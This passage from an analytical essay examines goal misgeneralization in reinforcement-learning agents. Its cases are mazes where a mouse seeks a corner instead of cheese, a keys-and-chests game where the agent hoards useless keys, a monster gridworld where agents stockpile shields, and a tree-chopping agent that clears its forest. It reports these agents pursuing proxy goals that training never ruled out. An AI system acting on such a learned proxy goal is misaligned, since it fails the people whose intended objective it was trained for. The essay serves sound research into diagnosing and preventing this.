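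Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of targets it trained on. Its average prediction error, measured as the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies, was 0.151. The error was 0.153 for a version that used both stages but ignored their order, 0.204 for one that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for one that predicted every outcome with equal probability. Earlier targets clearly affect the agent's preferences, but their order seems to matter only a little on average.

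### Training levels that separate the goals

One objection to both of Langosco and colleagues' mazes is that training never required the agent to choose between the intended goal and the proxy. Enlarging the region where the cheese can appear answers this only in part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer it properly, because they include levels that distinguish the two goals in the training mix and count them.

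Their formal setting is a family of environments that share the same actions and the same rules and differ only in the level, written θ. The description leaves the reward function out, so that they can score one policy π under both the true goal and the proxy goal. The policy can see the whole level. For the true goal they define three quantities:

- The expected value V(π, θ) is the discounted return that π earns on average in level θ.
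- The expected value V(π, Λ) is the average of V(π, θ) over levels drawn from a distribution Λ.
- The expected regret G(π, θ) is the best expected value that any policy could reach in level θ, minus V(π, θ).

The goal of ordinary training is to maximise V(π, Λ) for a fixed mix of levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training mix and a larger share β of the deployment mix. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the maximum. The argument sketched earlier with the warehouse robot then takes five steps.

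1. Take a policy that is best for the proxy goal in every level. Where several such policies exist in a distinguishing level, take one that loses more than some amount C of the true return.
2. In a non-distinguishing level this policy loses nothing, because by definition whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.
3. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1. Averaged over the training mix, it therefore loses at most α.
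4. If α is no larger than ε, the policy is within the margin, and training may stop there.
5. In deployment it loses more than C in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is more than β × C.

A numerical example shows how little pressure training puts on the wrong policy. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for the cheese, every route is 20 steps long and the discount factor is 0.999, so the cheese is worth about 0.981 at the start. The cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels and elsewhere in the other 10. In deployment, it is elsewhere in 90 percent of levels.

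| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the cheese | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Walks to the cheese but wastes 10 steps in every level | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Walks straight to the corner and stays there | 0.971 | 0.098 |

A slightly clumsy mouse with the right goal and an efficient mouse with the wrong goal get the same training score, about 0.01 below the best possible average. A training run that stops at that score could have produced either mouse.

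To find out whether training produces such a policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. They trained agents with PPO on mixes in which 0.001 to 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. The ordinary method, which they call domain randomization, draws a fresh batch of levels from the mix for each round of training. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

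| Game | Reward | Common training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

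Below these shares, the agents did badly at test. They still did well on the common levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly under the proxy's formula by reaching the corner or the dish. A proxy formula is hard to write down for keys and chests, so the researchers counted how many keys the agent carried.

The agents in the corner game trained for 200 million steps, with 256 levels in each round of 32,768 steps. When 1 percent of levels had the cheese placed at random, the agents trained on roughly 15,000 such levels, and the mouse still learned to go to the corner. CoinRun agents improved a great deal with random coins in 2 percent of levels, so the share an agent needs depends on the game.

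Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of the enlarged cheese region. In the distinguishing levels, they kept the cheese within a square around the corner, and they tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training gave low scores for every size of square.

### Was the reward correct on all of these levels?

As far as the formulas go, the reward was correct. In the corner game, the mouse got its point for reaching the cheese, wherever it was, and never for reaching the corner. The researchers wrote down the true goal as the training reward, and it applied in levels the agents met that distinguished that goal from the alternative, so there is no doubt about who set the goal or when. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 percent of the corner levels and 7 percent of the others. Every policy scores zero in those levels, which wastes some training but does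 not reward the wrong behaviour.

The discount and the time limit did not push the mouse towards the corner either. An episode lasted up to 128 steps, and each step of delay reduced the reward by a tenth of a percent. A mouse that checked the corner first and then went to the cheese would usually have kept most of its return, but agents with low test scores were not doing that. In the dish game, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer reach the cheese. If anything, this rule makes training discourage the proxy more strongly.

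The agents also seem to have been capable of doing better. The mouse sees the entire level, and one layer of the input shows only the cheese, so the cheese cannot scroll out of view or blend into a wall as the coin might in CoinRun. Agents with the same kind of network learned to reach the cheese when they trained only on distinguishing levels.

This matters for the dispute about whether the training environment is part of the specification. When the cheese is in the corner of every level, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores the maximum on the training objective. Once 1 percent of the levels have the cheese elsewhere, only a mouse that goes to the cheese scores the maximum, and the trained agent falls short of it. So even someone who counts the environment as part of the specification has to say that the optimiser failed, not the designers. A critic can still say that a 1 percent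 share gives the intended goal too little weight, which is fair advice to designers but a different complaint from saying that the objective favoured the corner.

The dish game is weaker evidence than the corner game, because the researchers designed its input to favor the dish. The agent's input is a stack of yes-or-no grids, and in the main experiments six of them marked the position of the dish while only one marked the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did this to get a clearer failure. With a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Extra grids made the agent much more likely to learn to seek the dish. The reward was the same in all these runs, so they show that the form of the input can decide which goal an agent learns.

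Longer training helped a little in the dish game. At a share of 0.1 percent, the ordinary agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should shrink the margin ε. At lower shares, the ordinary agents still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods below did after 200 million.

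### Choosing levels by regret

The regret-based methods change the mix of levels but not the reward formula. Their objective is minimax expected regret. For each policy, a hypothetical adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret. Training looks for the policy with the smallest value of this maximum expected regret.

In the numerical example, the clumsy mouse has a regret of about 0.01 in every level, so that is its worst case. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in 990 levels and a regret of 0.981 in the other 10. An adversary would show it only those 10, so its worst case is 0.981. The two mice therefore have very different worst-case regrets, although ordinary training could not distinguish them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Since the policy can see the level, some policy has no regret in any level. Any policy whose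 worst-case regret is within ε of that ideal has an average regret of at most ε, whatever mix of levels it meets in deployment.

When the researchers had the adversary simply look for levels with low returns, it filled most of its collection with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. The agents learned almost nothing, even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of zero.

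The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, which real methods only approximate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it has kept and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. Each method needs an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The researchers used either the exact value, which they could calculate for these small games, or the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

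In the corner game, every combination worked at a share of 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact values did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent. Each of the other combinations also failed when the share was low enough, and simple replay with estimated values was the least robust overall. Maps of the corner game also showed cheese positions that an otherwise good agent did not handle.

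All of these methods need distinguishing levels. When their share was zero, there were none for replay to find, and the edits in the main experiments moved walls and starting positions but never moved the cheese away from the corner. ACCEL succeeded at a share of zero once the researchers allowed edits that put the cheese in random places, but they had then, in effect, supplied the missing situations themselves by deciding what the edits could change.

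The worst result came from keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated values did worse than ordinary training. In a level with many keys and only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the best return on record is well below what a good policy could achieve. The estimated regret is then too small, and ACCEL skips the levels where the agent could learn the most.

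## Keys and chests: an agent that gathers keys it cannot use

Langosco and colleagues took the keys-and-chests game from Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019 as a simple way to produce an agent with a wrong goal. His proposal includes a prediction and a plan for testing it, so there is an unusually good record of what people expected before anyone had trained an agent on the game.

### Barnett's prediction

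An agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it and can carry any number of them. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the agent gets a reward, and the key and chest disappear. Any key opens any chest. Stepping on a chest without a key does nothing.

In the training mazes, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Barnett expected an agent trained there to learn to collect as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. He predicted that in the test mazes, where keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, the agent would spend all its time collecting keys and get no reward. He compared this to the human craving for calories, which made sense when food was scarce but does harm now that food is plentiful.

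Barnett wanted to test the agent in a maze much larger than any in training, with far more keys than chests. An agent that found its way around easily and picked up many keys, but opened few or no chests, would have kept its skills but lost the goal. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded ones, one using the best strategy for collecting keys and the other using the best strategy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

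This is a good design because a key collector opens any chest that happens to lie on its route. Its score therefore shows how many chests an agent would open by accident, as the invisible coin did in CoinRun. The chest opener's score shows how many chests an agent could have opened.

Some commenters on the proposal were less sure what the result would mean. Barnett had presented the game as a way to create a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Mikulik liked the game but doubted that key-collecting would be enough evidence of mesa-optimisation if the agent's policy was very simple. Comparison with the hand-coded agents doesn't remove this doubt, since it can show which goal the behaviour fits but not whether the network searches for anything. Another commenter asked why the search mattered, when the argument for risk needs only skills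 that carry over to a new setting and a goal that does not. Langosco and colleagues take a similar position and state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

A third commenter expected the result to depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze might easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would also work at test. An agent that saw only a small patch would learn to grab every key it saw and might never go looking for chests. But in the later grid version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents that saw the whole grid still collected too many keys.

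### What the trained agent did

Langosco and colleagues built the game by adapting Heist, another of the Procgen games. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for collecting keys.

During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could not use half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying until the episode ended, leaving one or more chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

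This is much milder than what Barnett predicted. He expected the agent to collect keys and earn nothing, but this agent opened chests, and its main failing seems to have been opening the last of them late. Langosco and colleagues do not report a comparison with hand-coded agents, so it is hard to say how strongly the agent favoured keys.

Training never taught the agent to stop collecting keys, because every key it found could open a chest. Suppose a training maze has k keys and 2k chests. After opening n chests, the agent carries at most k − n keys, and 2k − n chests are still closed, so there are always at least k more closed chests than keys in its inventory. The most chests an agent can open in a maze is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. In training, one more key always raised that maximum. At test, any key beyond the number of chests is worthless, which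 was never the case in training.

The proxy goal matches the training reward less closely here than in the other games. In the corner maze, a mouse that cared only about the corner got full reward in training. An agent that cared only about keys would still have opened the chests it happened to walk over, but any key left in its inventory at the end would have earned nothing. Training therefore gave this agent some reason to visit chests as well, but did not settle whether it should keep gathering keys once it had enough.

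The agent could have done well without counting keys and chests, which nobody taught it to do. If it had gone to a chest whenever it carried a key and to a key whenever it carried none, it would have earned good rewards in both kinds of maze. So it is hard to excuse the detours on the grounds that the agent could not tell when it had enough keys.

The agent may also have learned to do its tasks in a certain order rather than to pursue a wrong goal. A reader of the first version of these experiments suggested that it might be following the rule "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether it went on to open the chests whenever it did not get stuck at its inventory. An agent following this rule would open every chest, given time. Most of the reported behaviour fits this rule as well as it fits the description that Langosco and colleagues give.

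### What the detours cost

Langosco and colleagues count behavior as goal misgeneralization only if it scores low on the training reward. They write that collecting all the keys first "offers no benefit to its episode reward" and would lower the time-discounted return. Both statements are correct, but collecting the keys first doesn't reduce the episode reward either, as long as the agent eventually opens every chest, and it lowers the discounted return only slightly.

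With their discount factor of 0.999, a chest that the agent opens 50 steps late keeps 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent, of its value, and one it opens 500 steps late keeps about 61 percent. The loss over the whole episode can be proportionally smaller, because a detour before the last chest delays only that chest.

Suppose a test maze has 5 chests and 10 keys, each chest is worth 1 point, and an efficient agent opens one chest every 20 steps.

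| Behaviour | Chests opened | Discounted return | Share of the efficient agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a chest every 20 steps | 5 | 4.71 | 100% |
| Spends 50 extra steps on keys before the last chest | 5 | 4.67 | 99% |
| Spends 500 extra steps on keys before the last chest | 5 | 4.35 | 92% |
| Spends 100 extra steps on keys before the first chest | 5 | 4.26 | 90% |
| Opens four chests, then chases its inventory until time runs out | 4 | 3.81 | 81% |

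None of these scores is as low as those in CoinRun or the corner maze, where an agent that missed its target got no reward. An agent that detours for spare keys and then opens every chest still gets the full reward and scores nearly the maximum on the training objective.

If the designers wanted the agent to leave useless keys alone, the high-or-low test awkwardly implies that the reward is misspecified, because an agent that collects those keys still gets full marks. That seems too harsh a judgment of a formula that rewards only chests. Still, it shows how much the case depends on the agent losing something it was supposed to get.

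How bad the detour looks also depends on the discount factor, even if the agent walks exactly the same route. Langosco and colleagues list a single discount factor for their Procgen experiments and do not present it as a measure of how urgently anyone wants chests opened. With a factor of 0.99, a 50-step detour would reduce the value of a chest to about 61 percent of what it would be without the detour. With a factor of 0.999, it would take a 500-step detour to reduce the value by the same amount.

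This doesn't mean that the discount caused the behaviour. Keys never gave any reward, and the discount favoured opening chests early, in training as much as at test, but only weakly. An agent that gathers the keys first and opens the chests afterwards loses a few percent of its training return, and real training can easily stop within a few percent of the optimum.

The time limit could matter, because a chest that the agent has not opened when the episode ends earns no reward. A 50-step detour will seldom make the agent miss a chest if the episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in CoinRun, but it often will if the episode lasts 100. Barnett's plan to use a very large maze with many keys would have made the test harsher, since an agent that fetched every key might have had no time left for chests.

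### The gap between training and test

Langosco and colleagues plotted the agent's average return during training and found that it was much lower on the test mazes than on the training mazes. This appears to contradict the small losses in the table.

But the two returns may not be comparable. In training, the number of keys limits how many chests an agent can open, while at test the number of chests does. The paper gives only the ratios, twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests at test, so the two limits may differ.

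| How the test mazes might differ | Training: keys / chests | Most chests anyone can open | Test: keys / chests | Most chests anyone can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers swapped | 5 / 10 | 5 | 10 / 5 | 5 |
| Same number of keys, fewer chests | 10 / 20 | 10 | 10 / 5 | 5 |
| Same number of chests, more keys | 5 / 10 | 5 | 20 / 10 | 10 |

If the number of keys stayed the same, a perfect agent's reward would fall by half at test time, so the reported drop could come mostly from the mazes. If instead the number of chests stayed the same, a perfect agent's reward would double, so any drop would be strong evidence against the agent.

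The fairest comparison swaps the numbers of keys and chests between the two kinds of maze. An ideal player would then need about the same time in both, because reversing a good route through one and exchanging its keys and chests gives a good route through the other, apart from the starting point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their grid version, with 3 of one and 10 of the other, so a player can open at most three chests in either kind of maze.

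If Langosco and colleagues also swapped the numbers, their plot is hard to reconcile with their description of the agent. An agent loses little return if it opens only its last chest late, and little on average if it only occasionally gets stuck at its inventory. For the return to be much lower, the agent would have to leave many chests closed, be extremely slow, or play in mazes with so few chests that a single closed one makes a big difference. So either the comparison is not like for like, or the failure was worse than their description suggests.

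The paper does not settle this because it does not state how many keys and chests there were, how long an episode lasted, what ended it or how many chests stayed closed. The team published its environment code, which should contain the key and chest counts and the rule for ending an episode. Finding how many chests stayed closed would take a new measurement, ideally as a share of the chests that could be opened, with Barnett's two hand-coded agents run on the same mazes for comparison.

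### Chasing the inventory

The inventory is the strangest part of the result, and the only part where the paper explicitly describes the agent failing to open chests. The keys in the inventory are icons that the game draws inside the image the network receives. They represent keys the agent has already collected, and the agent cannot reach the icons by walking towards them.

Walking towards the icons earns nothing even under a formula that rewards collecting keys, though it will seem fitting to someone who thinks the agent wants keys. An agent that was good at collecting keys would know which ones it already had. While it is stuck in the corner, the agent isn't competently pursuing chests or keys, so these episodes fit the definition of goal misgeneralization badly. They would fit if its goal were to approach anything that looks like a key, but that is little more than a description of what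 it did.

A failure of perception explains this part better. The network gets only an image, and it seems to have confused the icons of keys it holds with keys it could pick up. The test mazes made this mistake more likely. If they swapped the numbers of keys and chests, so that training mazes had k keys and 2k chests and test mazes had 2k keys and k chests, the agent never carried more than k keys in training. In a test maze, an agent that has gathered all the keys and has one chest left carries k + 1 keys, so the row of icons is longer than any it saw in training.

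The mistake is still evidence of what the agent pursues. An agent that headed for a chest whenever it carried a key would not be led astray by mistaking the icons for real keys, because it would already have the key it needed. The mistake matters only because this agent pursues keys when it should pursue chests. The behavior therefore seems to result from both a perception error and a misplaced priority. The agent's detours to real keys had already shown that priority, and they involved no perception error.

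Langosco and colleagues inherited the icons that the agent could mistake for keys from the original Heist. *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments* describes a game in which the player has to open locks of three colours to steal a gem, and the screen shows which keys the player has collected. The adapted game needs the icons too, because the agent has no memory and could not otherwise tell whether it was carrying a key.

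A less confusing display, such as a row of plain dots, would have been easy to make. Training a new agent with dots would show how much of the failure came from the icons. If the new agent still fetched every spare key but no longer got stuck in the corner, the detours would reflect what it had learned to pursue, and the stuck episodes would reflect the icons. If the detours disappeared too, the case for a wrong goal would be much weaker. Until someone runs this test, it seems best to leave out the stuck episodes when judging the agent's goal, which removes the clearest examples of chests the agent left closed.

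The other possible fault in the environment is that no training maze contained a surplus of keys. This gap was deliberate, as in the corner maze. Barnett designed the game around it, and Langosco and colleagues created the gap to see what would happen. The reward formula was still correct in both kinds of maze.

### Chests or speed

The conclusions this case supports depend on what the designers wanted, and the record on that is fairly clear. Barnett wrote that training is meant to make the agent open as many chests as possible during an episode, and did not mention speed. Langosco and colleagues likewise call opening chests the intended objective, and their reward function has no penalty for wasted steps.

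If only the number of opened chests matters, an agent that collects ten keys for five chests and then opens all five has done its job, though the wasteful habit might hurt its performance in a larger maze or a shorter episode. The case then supports the claim only to the extent that the agent left chests closed that it had time to open, for reasons other than the confusing icons. The reported drop in return may include many such failures or hardly any. Keys and chests is therefore a plausible example of goal misgeneralization with a correct reward formula, but a much weaker one than CoinRun or the corner maze, where the loss is clear.

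If the designers cared about speed, the detours count as failures even when the agent opens every chest. The agent could have skipped the spare keys, and the training objective favoured skipping them. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the detours reduce the return only slightly, and a designer who minded them a lot should have included a larger penalty in the reward. A penalty of 0.01 points per step would be enough, because 100 steps spent on useless keys would then cancel the reward for a whole chest. An agent that trained with this penalty and still passed up an open route to the last chest to collect five more keys would be a much more convincing example.

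## Monster and tree gridworlds: whether a short horizon explains the behaviour

In keys and chests, the discount factor affected how bad the agent's detours looked, but it did not cause them. It is a more plausible cause in two small grid games that Shah and colleagues built, because in both the right behaviour depends on what happens much later. In one game, the agent trained in episodes of only 25 steps. In the other, it has to leave trees standing so that more will grow. If training counted too little of the future, each agent may have done what its training objective favoured, even with a correct reward formula.

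The horizon is how far into the future rewards count during training. Rewards after the end of the episode don't count, and the discount factor gives later rewards progressively less weight.

### The monster game

The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time a monster reaches it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no points, and the agent can hold at most ten. The monsters chase the agent, and on every turn they have a 20 percent chance of moving twice, so it cannot outrun them for long.

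A monster that hits an unshielded agent survives and can hit it again. In a sample run in the paper, an agent without a shield loses 1, 1 and 2 points in three successive steps. Shields are therefore very valuable while monsters are around. Once the agent has destroyed the last monster, it does best to ignore shields and collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten networks with different random seeds for at least 3 billion steps each, by which time scores had stopped improving. They dropped the best and worst network from each group of ten and ran each of the other eight for 100 test episodes.

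The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps of an episode, so shields mattered for nearly all of these agents' training. In the longer test, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. After the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moves at random.

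Shah and colleagues describe the possible goals as a spectrum, from preferring shields only while there are monsters (the intended goal) to always preferring shields. They place the 25-step agent in the middle. Their page of videos says that it "doesn't switch completely" to apples, so the failure is milder than in CoinRun.

The middle position is an average over eight networks. All eight agents could be compromising, or a few could be hoarding while the rest mostly behave well. Dropping the best and worst seeds removes the networks that would help most to distinguish these two cases. But dropping them is unlikely to have created the difference between the 25-step and 200-step agents, since it trims both groups at both ends.

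### Two effects of a short episode

When an episode is cut to 25 steps, the agent hardly ever experiences a world without monsters, and training maximises a sum that excludes all reward after step 25. If the agent collects surplus shields because it lacks that experience, this is an ordinary case of goal misgeneralization. If it collects them because the sum excludes later rewards, the designers trained it for one task and tested it on another, which makes this a case of a faulty objective.

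The shortened sum pushes the wrong way to explain the result. An apple earns its point immediately, while a shield is worth only the losses it prevents before the episode ends. Suppose that a monster catches an unshielded agent once every five steps on average, and that a new shield would destroy this monster at once. Leaving the discount aside, the two objects are worth this much:

| Situation | Losses the shield prevents | Points for an apple |
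|---|---|---|
| 200 steps left | 40 | 1 |
| 25 steps left | 5 | 1 |
| 3 steps left | 0.6 | 1 |
| No monsters left, any number of steps | 0 | 1 |

A shield is worth less as the end of the episode approaches, and with fewer than five steps left the agent should take the apple instead. An agent that adapted perfectly to short episodes would so stockpile fewer shields than one that adapted to long episodes, but the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more.

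The 100-step agents provide even better evidence. Their training gave no weight to anything after step 100, just as the 25-step agents' training gave no weight to anything after step 25. In the second half of the test, the 100-step agents were as far outside their objective as the 25-step agents were, and they still went for apples. So passing the last step that counted in training is not enough to make an agent start hoarding shields.

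### Where the argument could fail

The table compares shields and apples during training, but most of the surplus appeared later in the test. After step 25, the shortened objective gives no reason to prefer either shields or apples, so it neither predicts the surplus nor rules it out. An agent's behaviour from that point depends on habits it learned in training, and the 25-step agents trained in a world full of monsters. The episode length did matter, but probably because it limited what the agents saw in training.

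The argument also assumes that the agent can tell how much time is left. Its input contains the grid and the number of shields it holds, but not the current step. Shah and colleagues describe the monster agent's network as a variant of their CoinRun network with a simpler image-processing part, so it presumably kept the LSTM, the memory component, and could learn to count steps. An agent that could not count would value shields equally at step 5 and step 24. But it would still have learned their value from episodes with about 12 steps left on average, compared with about 100 for the 200-step agent, so the short horizon would still discourage it from collecting shields, though less strongly.

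Some of the 25-step agent's behaviour could also be a malfunction, because by step 60 of the test its memory holds a longer history than any it had in training. But it kept collecting shields at a rate well above random, so it could still navigate.

A short horizon could also indirectly lead agents to collect surplus shields. The benefit of destroying a monster early takes time to accumulate, so the 25-step agents may have learned to put less effort into it. If monsters survived longer in their test episodes, those agents would have needed shields for longer. The published curves average over all test episodes, including those in which some monsters survived, so this may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the researchers also saw the agents collect extra shields when no monsters were left. The right measure would be the number of shields each agent picked up after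 destroying its last monster.

Stockpiling shields would be sensible if new monsters could arrive later. Shields evidently do come back, since the agent can hold ten and the grid starts with five. The paper never states whether monsters do, but it says that the best policy without monsters is to go for apples, which would be odd if more monsters were coming. The agents trained on longer episodes played under the same rules for billions of steps and stopped seeking shields once the monsters were dead. If monsters returned at all often, those agents should have learned to keep a reserve.

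However, the 25-step agents had almost no evidence on this question. An agent that aimed only for apples and safety but expected more monsters would also hoard shields. The experiment cannot distinguish this agent from one that pursues shields for their own sake, and the two may not differ at all in a network that never learned to separate its expectations from its preferences.

Finally, the horizon may have been longer than it looks. Some training programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. The objective then extends past step 25, and the time limit explains even less of the behaviour. The paper does not specify whether its agents used this method.

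### An experiment that would separate the two

Training new agents in 25-step episodes, some of which start without monsters, would settle the matter. Some of these monster-free episodes should also give the agent a few shields at the start, because it usually has some by the time the monsters are gone. This would change the agent's experience but not the horizon. If the new agents went for apples once the monsters were gone in a 200-step test, the short horizon did not cause the original behaviour. If they still hoarded shields, the short horizon would become the leading explanation.

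The reverse experiment would use 200-step episodes in which a new monster replaces each one the agent destroys, so the horizon is long but the agent never sees a world without monsters. If the agent hoarded shields after the experimenters removed the monsters, lack of experience with such a world would be enough to cause the failure.

Another test would need no new training. One could put the existing 25-step agents in a grid without monsters and stop after 25 steps. Every step would then count towards their training objective, under which only apples earn reward. An agent that passed up apples for shields there would be doing badly on that objective, and the short episodes could not explain its behaviour.

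How many monster-free starts an agent needs is a separate question. One could test it by varying their share of the training episodes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with distinguishing levels. The original experiment probably contained a few distinguishing situations, since monsters were present "almost always" in the first 25 steps. Training lasted three billion steps, or 120 million episodes of 25 steps. If the agent destroyed the last monster with three steps to go in one episode out of a thousand, it would have met a monster-free grid in 120,000 episodes. But it could have collected at most three apples in each, so preferring shields would have lowered its average score per episode by at most 0.003 points, a loss that training can easily leave in place.

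Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments. None of the three games in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share has monsters. *jaxgmg*, a code library of small games for studying goal misgeneralization, includes a rebuilt version of the monster gridworld called Monster World, but its training code so far runs only on the cheese-in-the-corner game, and it gives no results for agents in Monster World. Until someone runs the experiments, lack of experience is the better explanation, mainly because the 100-step agents behaved well even beyond their own horizon.

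### The tree game

In their other game, Shah and colleagues put the agent in a 10 by 10 grid with ten trees. It gets 1 point for every tree it chops, and nothing else affects the score. The agent learns while it acts, with no episodes or resets, so any damage it does lasts until the trees grow back. To speed up learning, the researchers ran 256 copies of the grid at once.

When fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one may appear in a random empty square. If n trees are standing, the chance of this at each step is

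r(n) = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

The formula makes a thin forest grow more slowly and a bare grid almost never recover.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that always leaves nine trees can harvest more than three times as many trees per step as one that always leaves a single tree. Losing the last tree matters far more than losing any other, but the early losses are easy to overlook because the growth rate falls by only about a fifth between nine trees and five.

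At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped, and the grids usually had ten trees. It then learned to chop, and its reward rose. Soon it was chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and it cleared every tree from most of the 256 grids. A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forests and the reward recovered. By the end it hardly tried to chop when six or fewer trees were standing, chopped readily at seven or more, and usually kept between six and nine. The published curves show one randomly chosen run, and the researchers report the same pattern with other seeds.

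To measure this effort, they took copies of the agent from different stages of training and ran each for 200 steps in a grid where every felled tree grew back at once. They then calculated a score called affinity by comparing each copy with a random policy and a greedy policy that always heads for trees. Affinity is about 0 for an agent that chops no more trees than the random policy and about 1 for one that chops as many as the greedy policy. It shows that the early agent was trying to fell scarce trees rather than just bumping into them.

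### When chopping the last tree pays

Rewarding each felled tree favours sustainable chopping only if future rewards carry enough weight. A simplified calculation gives the threshold. Suppose that one tree is left and the agent is standing next to it.

If the agent chops the tree, it gets 1 point now and practically nothing afterwards. If it spares the tree, each later step brings a new tree with a chance of 0.087. The agent can chop the newcomer and always leave one standing. Assuming that it reaches each new tree immediately, this plan is worth

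0.087 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.087 × γ / (1 − γ).

The two plans are equal when γ is 1/1.087, or about 0.92.

| Discount factor | Value of chopping the last tree | Value of sparing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 0.997 | 1 | 28.8 |

With the same reward formula, the choice of discount factor can determine whether clearing the forest is the designers' mistake or the agent's. At 0.90, an agent that clears the forest is maximising its training objective, so the designers have misspecified the task. At 0.99, the same behaviour loses the agent a lot of reward.

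The calculation leaves out walking time. If the agent needs six steps to reach each new tree, the sustainable plan's rewards come a little later and the threshold rises to about 0.94, which is still well below 0.99.

The same reasoning works for the other trees. An agent that keeps the forest at n − 1 trees instead of n gets 1 extra point now and loses r(n) − r(n − 1) points at every later step. It should make this trade only if γ is below 1 / (1 + r(n) − r(n − 1)). This threshold is about 0.95 for the second-last tree, 0.978 for the fifth and 0.987 for the ninth. So an agent with γ = 0.95 should cut the forest down to one or two trees, while an agent with γ = 0.99 should keep nine.

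### The discount factor they probably used

Shah and colleagues do not state the discount factor for either gridworld, but a reader can trace it through their references. They trained both agents with the same method as their CoinRun agent. For CoinRun, they used the settings for Atari video games from *V-MPO* (2019), the paper that introduced the training algorithm, and the discount is not among the changes they list.

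*V-MPO* reports a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari agents that learned a single game and 0.99 for agents that learned all 57 games at once. Shah and colleagues describe a network with one LSTM of 256 units, which matches the multi-game agent, while the single-game agents had a different kind of memory. Their discount factor was therefore probably 0.99. This is an inference from borrowed settings, and the code that would confirm it is not public, but both values are far above 0.92.

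The agent's final behaviour supports the inference. It learned to leave six trees standing, which is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.98, ignoring time spent walking. With a discount factor of 0.95, more training should have led it to leave far fewer standing.

The horizon could still have been shorter in practice than the discount suggests. With the Atari settings, the algorithm learns from stretches of 63 steps and relies on the critic to estimate all later rewards, and those estimates are poor early in training. But with a discount factor of 0.99, sparing the last tree is worth about 4 points within the first 63 steps, compared with 1 point for chopping it. So even an agent whose critic gave no information about later rewards had reason to spare the tree.

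The borrowed settings also matter for the monster game. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of a point 25 steps away to 0.78, so it has only a mild effect in such a short episode, and it was presumably the same for all three groups of agents. The settings for many games also limit the reward at each step to between −1 and 1. If Shah and colleagues kept that limit, an agent that took two hits in one turn lost 1 point in training instead of 2. This would be a small flaw in the training reward, but it would make shields less valuable, so it could not explain why the agents collected too many.

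### What the recovery says about the objective

The agent's recovery is the best evidence that the objective was sound. The reward formula, the algorithm and presumably the discount stayed the same throughout the run. If the objective had favoured clearing the forest, further training should have strengthened that habit. But training moved the agent away from the habit as soon as there were enough trees to learn from.

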